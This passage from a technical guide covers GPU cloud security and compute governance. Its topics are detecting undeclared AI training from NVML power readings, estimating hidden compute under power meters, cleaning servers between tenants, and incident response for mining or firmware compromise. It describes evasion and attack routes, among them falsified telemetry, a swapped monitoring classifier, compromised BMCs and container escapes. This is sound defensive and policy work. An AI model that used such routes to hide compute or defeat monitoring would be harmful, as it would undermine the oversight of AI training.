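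In Rahman and Tajdari's own test, 97.4% of the same classifier's alerts were real, because more than half of the test cases were training, compared with 1% of the jobs in the example. If every false declaration used the most effective disguise, which the classifier detected 42.6% of the time, the provider would get about 43 real alerts and the same 303 false ones.

The example applies the error rates to whole jobs, which may not be how Rahman and Tajdari measured them. They calculated accuracy over 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs but do not state the unit for recall and false positives. Their figures allow a check. If s is the share of test cases that were training, then

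share of alerts that are real = recall × s / (recall × s + false positive rate × (1 − s))

The published precision (97.39%), recall (98.90%) and false positive rate (3.06%) imply that about 54% of the cases were training. Training made up 62% of the runs, so the cases were probably windows rather than whole runs.

A GPU that works for a full day produces 5,760 windows, and a 3.06% error rate would wrongly flag about 176 of them, so an alarm on every suspicious window would be useless. If the errors were random, a provider could avoid nearly all false alarms by flagging a job only when most of its windows look like training.

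The errors are unlikely to be that random. An unusual inference service that resembles training at noon will probably resemble it at midnight too. In the worst case, all the errors come from the same 3% of honest jobs, and the provider is back to 303 false alarms. To estimate its actual false alarm rate, the provider can run the classifier for a few weeks on jobs whose purpose it already knows and count the ones misclassified.

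Heim and colleagues were wary of such classifiers before Rahman and Tajdari developed theirs. They noted that earlier versions had told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, but that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more uniform software than real customers use. They also warned that even a 5% error rate may be too high when an error could lead to a false report to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari's test has a similar limitation to the earlier ones, since they wrote or chose every job in it.

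The proposed solution is to make the classifier one step in a longer process. The provider would first list the hardware configurations large enough to train an advanced model. It would check the identity of any customer who wants one and ask what they will use it for. It would then run the classifier to test that declaration, and investigate further if the result is unclear.

Checking the largest customers first greatly reduces the number of false alerts. If only 50 of the 10,000 jobs are large enough to matter and one of them is undeclared training, the provider can expect one real alert and one or two false ones, few enough to investigate by hand.

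### Three guarantees the hardware would have to give

An operator who controls the server can falsify its NVML readings, as some cryptojackers already do. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their result conditional on three guarantees that software alone cannot provide:

1. The monitoring program reads its figures from a source that the operator cannot alter, such as a protected part of the GPU's firmware.
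2. The hardware signs the readings before they travel to the verifier and ties them to a fresh random number, so that nobody can substitute readings from an innocent job or replay old ones.
3. The server proves that it started the genuine monitoring software, so that the operator cannot swap in a classifier that labels everything as inference.

Attestation already does something similar for firmware hashes, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) states that the tamper-resistant readings and attested monitoring firmware needed here do not exist yet. A regulator that suspects an operator therefore can't rely on the 98.2% figure today.

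A provider that suspects its tenant may be better placed to detect hidden workloads, depending on the form of rental. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the host's operating system or hypervisor. That fits a container, where the provider runs the driver and takes the readings, but not bare metal or a virtual machine with a whole GPU, where the tenant installs the driver and could alter NVML. In those cases the provider has to rely on meters, network counts and tests timed from outside the server.

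### Detectors that answer other questions

Other monitoring systems use different data and often look for something other than training. Their accuracy figures are therefore not directly comparable.

| Detector | What it looks for | Data it needs | Cost | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Whether a GPU is training | Nine NVML readings a second | Not measurable | 98.2% |
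| WAVE | Which kind of inference is running | 24 detailed counters for each GPU program | Adds 1,200–5,300% to running time | 87–93% |
| ShadowScope | Whether a known program runs as it should | Performance counters, reference recordings and changes to the program | 4.6% for a proposed hardware version | Recall 95–100%, false positives 2–9%, averaged by type of attack |
| Chen and colleagues | Unusual behaviour on a server | About 400 readings, ten times a second | Under 2% | No reliable labels to test against |
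| *eACGM* | Several programs sharing one GPU | NVML readings | About 8% | 65% |

WAVE, which Rahman and Tajdari compare with their own system, relies on a debugging tool for GPU programs. A job that normally takes an hour would take 13 to 54 hours under it. That could suit an occasional test on a sample of work, but no customer would accept that slowdown all the time.

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a GPU program's behavior with a recording of a trusted run, so it is useful only if the verifier already knows what should be running. The recording includes measurements such as how many instructions the program executes and how often it reads memory. Markers at the start and end of each part of the program allow a section-by-section comparison, and four mismatches in a row trigger an alarm.

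Almusaddar and colleagues tested ShadowScope on benchmarks and image-recognition models while attacking the GPU in four ways. It did worst on a fast sorting program, catching 87% of the attacks but also flagging 25% of the clean runs, because the program finished before the counters had taken 20 readings. The 4.6% slowdown in the table is for a design that would add new circuits to the GPU, and the version that works on current cards is slower. Only code in the same program session can read the counters, so a provider could not use the method on an uncooperative customer. An outside verifier might use it to check that a declared program is the one running.

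*Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns what is normal for a server from that server's recent past, without needing examples of bad behaviour. In the current version, three statistical tests examine each three-second window, and the system reports the window if two of them find it abnormal. It uses only data available on the server's host, which suits a provider that cannot look inside a customer's virtual machine.

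The system was built to find faults that slow AI work, such as a badly set power limit, which it detected in about 34 seconds on a server running a large language model. Chen and colleagues didn't test it on mining or undeclared training. A hidden workload that starts halfway through a job might well stand out, but one that is already running when monitoring begins and stays steady, as mining tends to, could become part of the system's baseline.

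The detector in *eACGM* (2025) comes closest to addressing undisclosed sharing. *eACGM* ran several programs on the same GPU and grouped the NVML readings to find the unusual ones. The detector was 65% accurate, which is not much better than guessing if half the cases are shared. Chen and colleagues found that it missed all four of their test faults when it ran on the host, because it needs information from inside the customer's software. A tenant who suspects sharing will probably learn more from repeated speed tests.

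### AI models served on stolen GPUs

A classifier that looks for training will not flag an intruder who runs a model on someone else's GPUs, because it will correctly label the work as inference. It is more useful to check whether the owner expected any inference on those cards.

Some intruders steal a password or access key for a cloud company's AI service and send requests at the victim's expense, without ever touching the victim's servers. The model runs on the cloud company's machines, so GPU readings don't help the victim detect the theft. It shows up only in the bill and the service's request log. Google's researchers warn that the charges can mount within hours, so a daily spending alert may come too late, and a hard spending limit is safer.

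Other intruders install a model on a server they have broken into. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so the download should be visible in the network switch's traffic counts. The model stays in GPU memory between requests, so cards with no job assigned hold many gigabytes of data while their utilisation is near zero. Requests come from outside addresses that the organisation doesn't recognise. Power draw rises and falls with demand from the intruder's customers, so it may look quite unlike a miner's steady load.

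A test model that a colleague forgot to shut down would leave almost the same traces as a hidden workload. Asking the team is the quickest way to rule that out, and checking which outside addresses the machine connects to should settle most of the remaining cases.

If a tenant runs a model on a server without a login, an intruder may be able to use it without installing anything. The GPU's work would look normal except that there is more of it, so to detect the misuse the tenant would have to compare the number of requests the server received with the number its own users sent.

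### Measuring how much computing was done

Rules on AI training often depend on the amount of computing used, so a verifier also needs to estimate that amount. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The simplest version uses billing records to multiply the number of GPUs by their top speed and the hours rented, which gives the most work the customer could have done. Customers can hardly falsify this figure, because the provider assigned the machines.

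Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days takes about 60,000 H100s running at 34% of top speed. At NVIDIA's rating of 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second for the SXM version, the same assumptions give closer to 38,000. Very few customers rent even 38,000 GPUs, so without any monitoring a provider can identify nearly everyone who could cross the threshold. A customer who splits a training run among providers will have a smaller total at each one, so Heim and colleagues suggest recording how fast a customer can compute as well as the total.

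Billing records give only an upper limit, and they are of little use if the operator is the suspect. A power meter that the operator cannot tamper with looks like a better source, since every calculation uses energy. Kimpson and colleagues tested how much computing a dishonest operator could hide from such a meter. Their measure, β, is the most hidden computing consistent with the power record, divided by the amount of declared work the machine could do in the same period.

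On A100s, β was 1.16 in the worst case. At a site with 1,000 A100s, meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to what 1,160 of them would do at full speed. β can exceed one because an A100 performs some kinds of calculation faster than the declared kind. Hidden work is hard to rule out because the meter records only total energy, while the energy used per calculation depends on the type of calculation and the chip's settings.

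The worst case assumes that every unknown quantity favours the cheater at once, which real hardware may not allow. In a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed to match the expected energy, at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity stayed hidden. In the case most favourable to the verifier, β fell to 0.059, or 59 GPUs' worth at the same site. That case requires extra powers, such as rerunning the declared work under the same conditions. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place, which the verifier would have to check separately.

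A power meter is much better at catching an intruder's miner, as in the earlier example of a server drawing 7.8 kW, than an operator's undeclared work. An intruder doesn't control the rest of the load, but an operator can arrange the declared work so that the total power draw still looks normal when undeclared work is added.

### Confidential computing and the provider's duty to know

Confidential computing protects tenants by preventing the cloud provider from inspecting their workloads, even when the provider has a good reason to. The provider can then rely only on its billing records, power meters and network traffic counts.

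Heim and colleagues argue that providers should have legal duties to keep records, verify what large customers are doing and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. They compare this to banks, which have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. But they reject direct access to customers' code and data. They think a provider needs to know who the customer is, roughly what kind of work is running, and how much computing it uses. Six cloud providers they interviewed said they often collect the relevant technical data already, to keep their services running well.

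Several proposals go further and depend on reliable detection. Rahman and Tajdari cite a draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues that would restrict or ban training above set thresholds while leaving inference unrestricted. A regulator enforcing it would have to distinguish training from inference on every large cluster. Seferis and Fist argue that authorities could catch customers who split a training run among providers, but only if each provider can classify the work on its own machines.

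Rahman and Tajdari's readings contain no model weights, training data or code, so they call them privacy-preserving, but an observer may still infer private information from them. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out the design of an AI model from a GPU's magnetic field, or from power and energy counters that software can read. One reading a second probably reveals much less than a magnetic probe would. A provider can reduce the risk by deleting the raw readings after a short time and keeping only the classifier's results.

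Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing itself can ease the conflict. A tenant could use the protected hardware to prove a particular fact, such as that it did not train on a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use. As a smaller step, the tenant could run an agreed monitoring program inside its own protected virtual machine and use the CPU's signed report to show the provider that it did.

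This arrangement works well for a provider checking on a tenant, because the tenant cannot easily forge the CPU's report. It is much weaker for a regulator checking on an operator, because the operator has physical access to the processors and could use an attack like TEE.fail to steal the signing key.

A very large training run is hard to miss, even when the provider cannot see inside the virtual machines. According to Heim and colleagues, such a run uses tens of thousands of GPUs at a fairly constant rate. Its servers exchange data in regular patterns and send little outside the cluster. Encryption hides what the servers send, but the provider can still measure how much traffic passes between them. Smaller jobs leave a much fainter pattern, so confidential computing hides most of what the provider could otherwise see of the customers running them, whom it has the least reason to watch.

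The contract should cover any monitoring. Heim and colleagues say that providers would need clear terms on what they collect, how they store it and what they use it for. A tenant with sensitive work should also ask whether the provider shares its readings with a regulator, and whether the provider will tell the tenant about an alert before telling the regulator.

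## Confirming a compromise and returning the machine to service

An alert from any of these checks is a reason to investigate. Restarting the server, the usual fix for a misbehaving machine, can destroy evidence held only in memory. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards agency NIST, notes that a thorough investigation can conflict with a quick return to normal work. It advises weighing the two for each incident according to its scope, likely damage and urgency.

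### What the tenant does

1. Save the evidence. The tenant first copies records kept outside the server, such as network logs and bills, because an intruder on the server is least likely to have altered them. Next come any failed attestation report with its nonce, the contents of the server's memory, and the disks. The tenant hashes each copy and notes who made it and when.
2. Isolate the machine. The tenant uses the cloud account's network rules to cut every connection except one to the computer collecting the evidence. A firewall inside the server is a poor substitute, because an intruder with root can switch it off. If data is leaving the server, this step comes first.
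3. Revoke credentials. Working from another computer, the tenant replaces every password and access key that the server stored or that anyone typed into it. Attackers like those behind ShadowRay 2.0 look for cloud credentials, so cleaning only the server could leave them inside the cloud account.
4. Repeat the check by an independent route. A second tool that reads NVML adds nothing to the first. The tenant can instead compare a network alert with the provider's power data, or verify a failed attestation report on a different computer.
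5. Decide whether to keep the machine. The tenant often doesn't need to find the cause. It can move to another server, start from a clean image and give the evidence to the provider.

The tenant should not release the machine until the provider has agreed to preserve it. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* explains that releasing a server in NICo, the company's management software for bare-metal clouds, automatically starts the process that erases its drives. Stopping the server is also risky. Oracle takes back a stopped bare-metal server, with any altered firmware, after 48 hours.

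A bare-metal server leaves fewer records than a virtual machine. Eclypsium notes that investigators have little access to hypervisor logs on bare metal, so the tenant should send the server's own logs to another computer from the first day of the rental.

Isolation doesn't work if the suspect owns the marketplace host, because the owner controls the network and can read the disks. The tenant should stop work, treat every secret that reached the machine as stolen, and report the owner to the marketplace.

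### What the provider does

The provider has evidence that the tenant lacks, including the BMC log, rack meter readings, switch counts and the list of everyone who has rented the machine. It should copy the BMC log early, since cleaning a server may delete it. The provider then stops assigning jobs to the server and moves it to a separate network, but leaves it running until the memory has been copied. The memory may contain a customer's private data, so the provider needs that customer's permission or a contract that allows the copying.

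The provider also needs to replace its own credentials. The BMC password is the most urgent, especially if it also works on other servers.

If one server is infected, others may be too. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking other likely targets for the same signs, and warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue elsewhere unnoticed. They also discuss diverting an attacker into a closed environment to observe the attacker's actions. Because this delays containment and the attacker may break into other systems in the meantime, they advise consulting the legal department first.

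The provider's repeat check should avoid any software the tenant controls. Starting the server from a clean image, as described earlier, is usually the most informative test. If it confirms the compromise, the provider should work out when the machine last passed a firmware check and notify everyone who has used it since.

### Rebuild, wipe, reflash or replace

Each finding justifies a different repair. A more drastic repair than necessary wastes time, while a weaker one can leave the attacker in place.

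| Finding | Repair | Check before reuse |
|---|---|---|
| A miner in a container, with no sign that it reached the host | Rebuild the container from a clean image | The host's logs, processes and container software |
| A rootkit in the server's kernel | Wipe the disks and reinstall the operating system | Firmware measurements, because the intruder had root |
| A firmware measurement that still fails after a full restart | Reflash the firmware | A new signed report with a fresh nonce |
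| A suspected change to the hardware | Replace the part or the whole server | The new part's identity, against the supplier's records |

If a miner is found in a container, the host needs checking too, because attackers sometimes escape containers. Ben-Sasson, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, describes using the same escape flaw at Azure, DigitalOcean and Replicate. Each attack began as an ordinary customer workload. At one company the impact was minor, at another the researchers moved on to other systems and alerted the security team, and at the third they took over the whole service. The tenant also has to close the attacker's way in, because a rebuilt Ray cluster will probably be infected again if its dashboard is still open.

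A single failed measurement does not justify reflashing, since known bugs and unsupported versions can also cause a failure. Signs of a hardware change include a GPU with an unfamiliar device identity, a broken seal, or a fault that survives reflashing. Nelson and colleagues say that all the compromised servers may need to be replaced when a highly sophisticated attacker's methods are not fully known. That advice suits a suspected state attacker better than criminals who install XMRig to mine cryptocurrency.

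### Restoring the firmware

Reinstalling the operating system rewrites the server's drives but not the flash memory that holds the VBIOS and the BMC's firmware. An altered BMC also keeps running during the reinstallation and may be able to interfere with it.

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) cover protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting such changes, and recovering from them quickly and securely. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* applies this approach to the server's start-up firmware and the BMC, with signature checks and secured storage as the main protection. Recovery needs a good copy of the firmware that the attacker could not have reached. According to NVIDIA's *Bare-metal Reprovisioning*, the BMC on the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, keeps such copies, called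 golden images. They are useful only if that BMC has not been compromised.

The provider should restore the BMC first, because it often installs the other firmware, and a compromised BMC could report an update that it never made. If the provider can't trust the BMC to update itself, it needs a separate security chip or a technician who writes to the flash memory directly. The provider then restores the start-up firmware, network cards and GPU board, using vendor images that it has checked on another computer. NVIDIA designed its H100 and H200 servers to reject unsigned images during an update, and documents the same protection for the B200. Fully disconnecting the machine from the mains then clears anything left in volatile memory.

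After that, the provider has to measure the firmware again. The GPU signs a new report, and the host can use measured boot, which records hashes of its start-up components so that a verifier can compare them with expected values. Secure Boot stops unsigned software from loading but keeps no such record. *How to enable Secure Boot for your AI workloads* (Strzelczyk and Eidelman, 2025) explains that Google Cloud virtual machines have Secure Boot off by default. Tenants who turn it on usually have to sign the GPU driver themselves, using a Google script that takes up to 30 minutes.

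Bethwaite (2018), in *outstanding issues with GPU passthrough*, reports that an NVIDIA employee advised against routinely reflashing GPUs between users, because a failure could make the card unusable. This advice is second-hand and eight years old, and NVIDIA now documents VBIOS updates for its own servers. More recently, when daniel400 asked on NVIDIA's forum for a reflashing tool in *How to reflash bricked RTX PRO 6000*, a respondent suggested first testing the GPU alone in another machine with a fresh operating system. This simple test shows whether the fault is in the card or the server.

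### Cleaning a server between customers

A good provider treats every returned machine as possibly compromised. NVIDIA's *Overview* of NICo lists "The machine is untrustworthy" as the first design principle. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* tells cloud operators to wipe memory, put the firmware on all devices into a known good state, and erase local drives whenever a server changes hands.

NICo automates much of this. It restarts the server into its own temporary system, moves it off the customer's network and erases the drives. It also checks the setting that makes the server overwrite its main memory at start-up, clears the InfiniBand network settings, and compares the hardware with its inventory. If a server's solid-state drives fail to erase, the server stays out of service.

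Firmware gets a lighter check, in which operators compare its version with the site's standard, but an altered image could report the same version number. Measured boot would provide stronger evidence, but it is optional, and operators can run it in a permissive mode that can allow a server into service despite a mismatch. NVIDIA recommends reflashing the firmware and fully disconnecting the power, both manual steps, only where site policy requires them. A provider could therefore run NICo as documented and still not follow NVIDIA's advice on firmware.

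NICo reports cleanup results for drives, main memory and InfiniBand, but has no separate result for GPU memory. Restarting the server normally clears GPU memory, but a tenant who wants proof should ask how the provider checks that the memory is clear.

Oracle's *Secure Compute* describes a stricter process for all its server types. Between tenancies, a dedicated hardware component restarts the server, has it install known firmware and confirms that the installation succeeded. Carne says Oracle built this in response to the threat of malware in start-up firmware and solid-state drives. *Secure Compute* does not mention the GPU's VBIOS, so a tenant should ask whether the process includes it.

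AWS says that launching one of its bare-metal servers usually includes a check of all the server's hardware and firmware, which can delay the launch by 20 minutes or more. It also says a separate security chip protects the firmware from unauthorised changes while a customer is using the machine.

CoreWeave and DigitalOcean, two smaller clouds, document less. CoreWeave, which specialises in GPUs, updates firmware and runs validation tests before a server joins its production fleet, but a tenant should ask whether it repeats this between customers. DigitalOcean customers must ask support to change start-up settings, according to the company's *Can I make BIOS-level changes to bare metal GPUs?* DigitalOcean's description of reprovisioning a server mentions erasing local data and reinstalling the operating system, neither of which removes altered firmware.

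Researchers have found that cleaning and isolation still fail. *Metal-as-a-Disservice* (Demirkapi, 2025), presented at DEF CON in August 2025, describes attacks on bare-metal clouds used for machine learning, including firmware implants that persisted on the servers. For *Too Close to the Metal*, Katchinskiy and Kadkoda (2026) tested GPU clouds as paying customers and reached the BMC of the server they had rented, along with shared storage. They also found BMCs exposed to the internet that offered power control and firmware updates. Neither talk's abstract names the providers or gives the number tested, so the results show that the problem continues, but not how common it is.

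### LeftoverLocals

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (January 2024) showed that one program could read data another had left in a GPU's local memory, a small, fast area inside the chip for temporary values. The researchers used the flaw to recover a language model's responses. NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that their devices were not affected, and Trail of Bits found no problem on the Intel GPU it tested. SC Media reported at the time that Apple and Qualcomm had fixed some of their affected chips. In rented hardware, the flaw matters mainly for AMD's GPUs.

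AMD has had a fix since May 2024, but owners have to turn it on. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears its registers between them. The mode is off by default because it slows GPUs that several programs would otherwise share. The bulletin, last revised in July 2025, gives different requirements for each product:

- For virtual machines sharing an MI300X, the provider needs the host driver update from May 2024.
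- The MI210 needs a newer host driver and a firmware update, both from June 2025.
- On a bare-metal MI300X, the tenant needs version 6.2.4 of ROCm, AMD's software for GPU computing.
- Owners of some older cards have to contact AMD.

AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* prescribes the same optional mode for a related leak. Software suppliers have been slower. In July 2024, Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) still listed the firmware package as vulnerable, with the fix deferred, in all seven Ubuntu releases it covered.

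A tenant on an AMD GPU cannot assume that this protection is active. The risk is greatest when customers share a GPU, or use containers one after another on a host that doesn't restart between them. The tenant should ask the provider for the driver version and whether the mode is turned on.

### What to put in the contract

Much of the evidence in an investigation belongs to the provider, so the tenant should secure access to it before signing a contract. Regenscheid recommends using the firmware guidelines when choosing what to buy, and renters can use them to question a provider.

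AWS has the clearest written commitment. AWS (2026) says its service terms include legally binding limits on its operators' access to customers' systems. It also provides attestation through NitroTPM, a security module for its virtual machines, which AWS says can prove that only trusted software, drivers and start-up processes are running. That attestation is separate from a GPU's signed report on its own firmware, which Google Cloud tenants can get on the confidential H100 machines described earlier.

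| Term | What to ask for | What providers offer |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Signed CPU and GPU reports whenever the tenant asks, using the tenant's nonce | GPU reports on Google Cloud's confidential H100 machines; software and start-up attestation on AWS |
| Firmware | Versions of every component at handover, and a record of each reinstallation | Reinstallation between customers at Oracle; checks at launch on AWS; updates before first use at CoreWeave |
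| Power data | Readings from a meter outside the server, at least once a minute, kept for 90 days | Usually a matter for negotiation |
| Notice of incidents | A deadline in hours, also covering incidents found after the tenant has left | Depends on the contract and local law |
| Preservation | A right to have the machine and its logs kept untouched for a fixed period | Usually a matter for negotiation |

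The terms in the last three rows are the easiest to forget, since providers rarely advertise them. Notice after a tenant leaves matters because the provider may discover altered firmware months after the tenant's data was on the machine. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to notify affected parties as their contracts require, so a tenant whose contract lacks such a term may have to rely on whatever the law provides.

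A large customer can negotiate all five. Someone renting one GPU by the hour usually has to accept the standard terms, so for sensitive work they should choose a provider whose published procedures already cover firmware.

### A power surplus, from alarm to reuse

In the earlier example, a provider found that an eight-GPU server with no scheduled jobs was drawing at least 3.1 kW more than the provider could explain. Each H100 rents for $2.74 an hour, so keeping the server out of use loses the provider $21.92 an hour if another customer would have rented it. The times below are illustrative.

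| Decision | Time | Lost rent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the server running, copy its memory, disks and logs, then cut the network and replace stored credentials | 6 hours | $132 |
| Start from a clean image | 2 hours | $44 |
| Wipe the disks, reflash the BMC and measure the firmware again | 4 hours | $88 |
| Run the server without jobs and watch the rack meter | 24 hours | $526 |

The provider watches the server's power meter while disconnecting the network. A miner that cannot reach its pool gets no new work and may stop, so a sudden fall in power would point to mining. If the power falls, and the server then drops to its normal 3.2 kW on the clean image, the provider wipes the original disk.

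The provider also reflashes the BMC, although there is no sign that anyone altered it. A miner that could falsify nvidia-smi output probably had root on the host, and a GPU attestation report doesn't cover the BMC. The GPUs pass a new check, so the provider leaves their VBIOS alone.

If the server had still drawn 7.8 kW with the clean image, the provider would have reflashed its firmware. If the extra draw remained, the provider would have moved the GPUs one at a time to another server to see whether it followed one of them. The provider would then have replaced the part responsible.

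The whole process costs about $790 in lost rent, plus staff time. If p is the probability that the server is compromised and L is the loss from returning it uncleaned, the process is worth its cost when

p × L > $790

If the next customer could lose a model worth $100,000, a 0.8% probability of compromise is enough to justify the process. If the server will only run public benchmarks and the likely loss is $5,000, the threshold rises to about 16%. These figures assume that the process always finds and removes the problem. If it works only half the time, both thresholds double. Once the provider has ruled out a faulty meter, an unexplained power draw of 3.1 kW on a server with no jobs is enough evidence to justify the process in either case.

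The final day of monitoring accounts for two-thirds of the cost. A provider could reasonably shorten it for the benchmark customer, but a miner that returns on a timer might take the full 24 hours to reappear.
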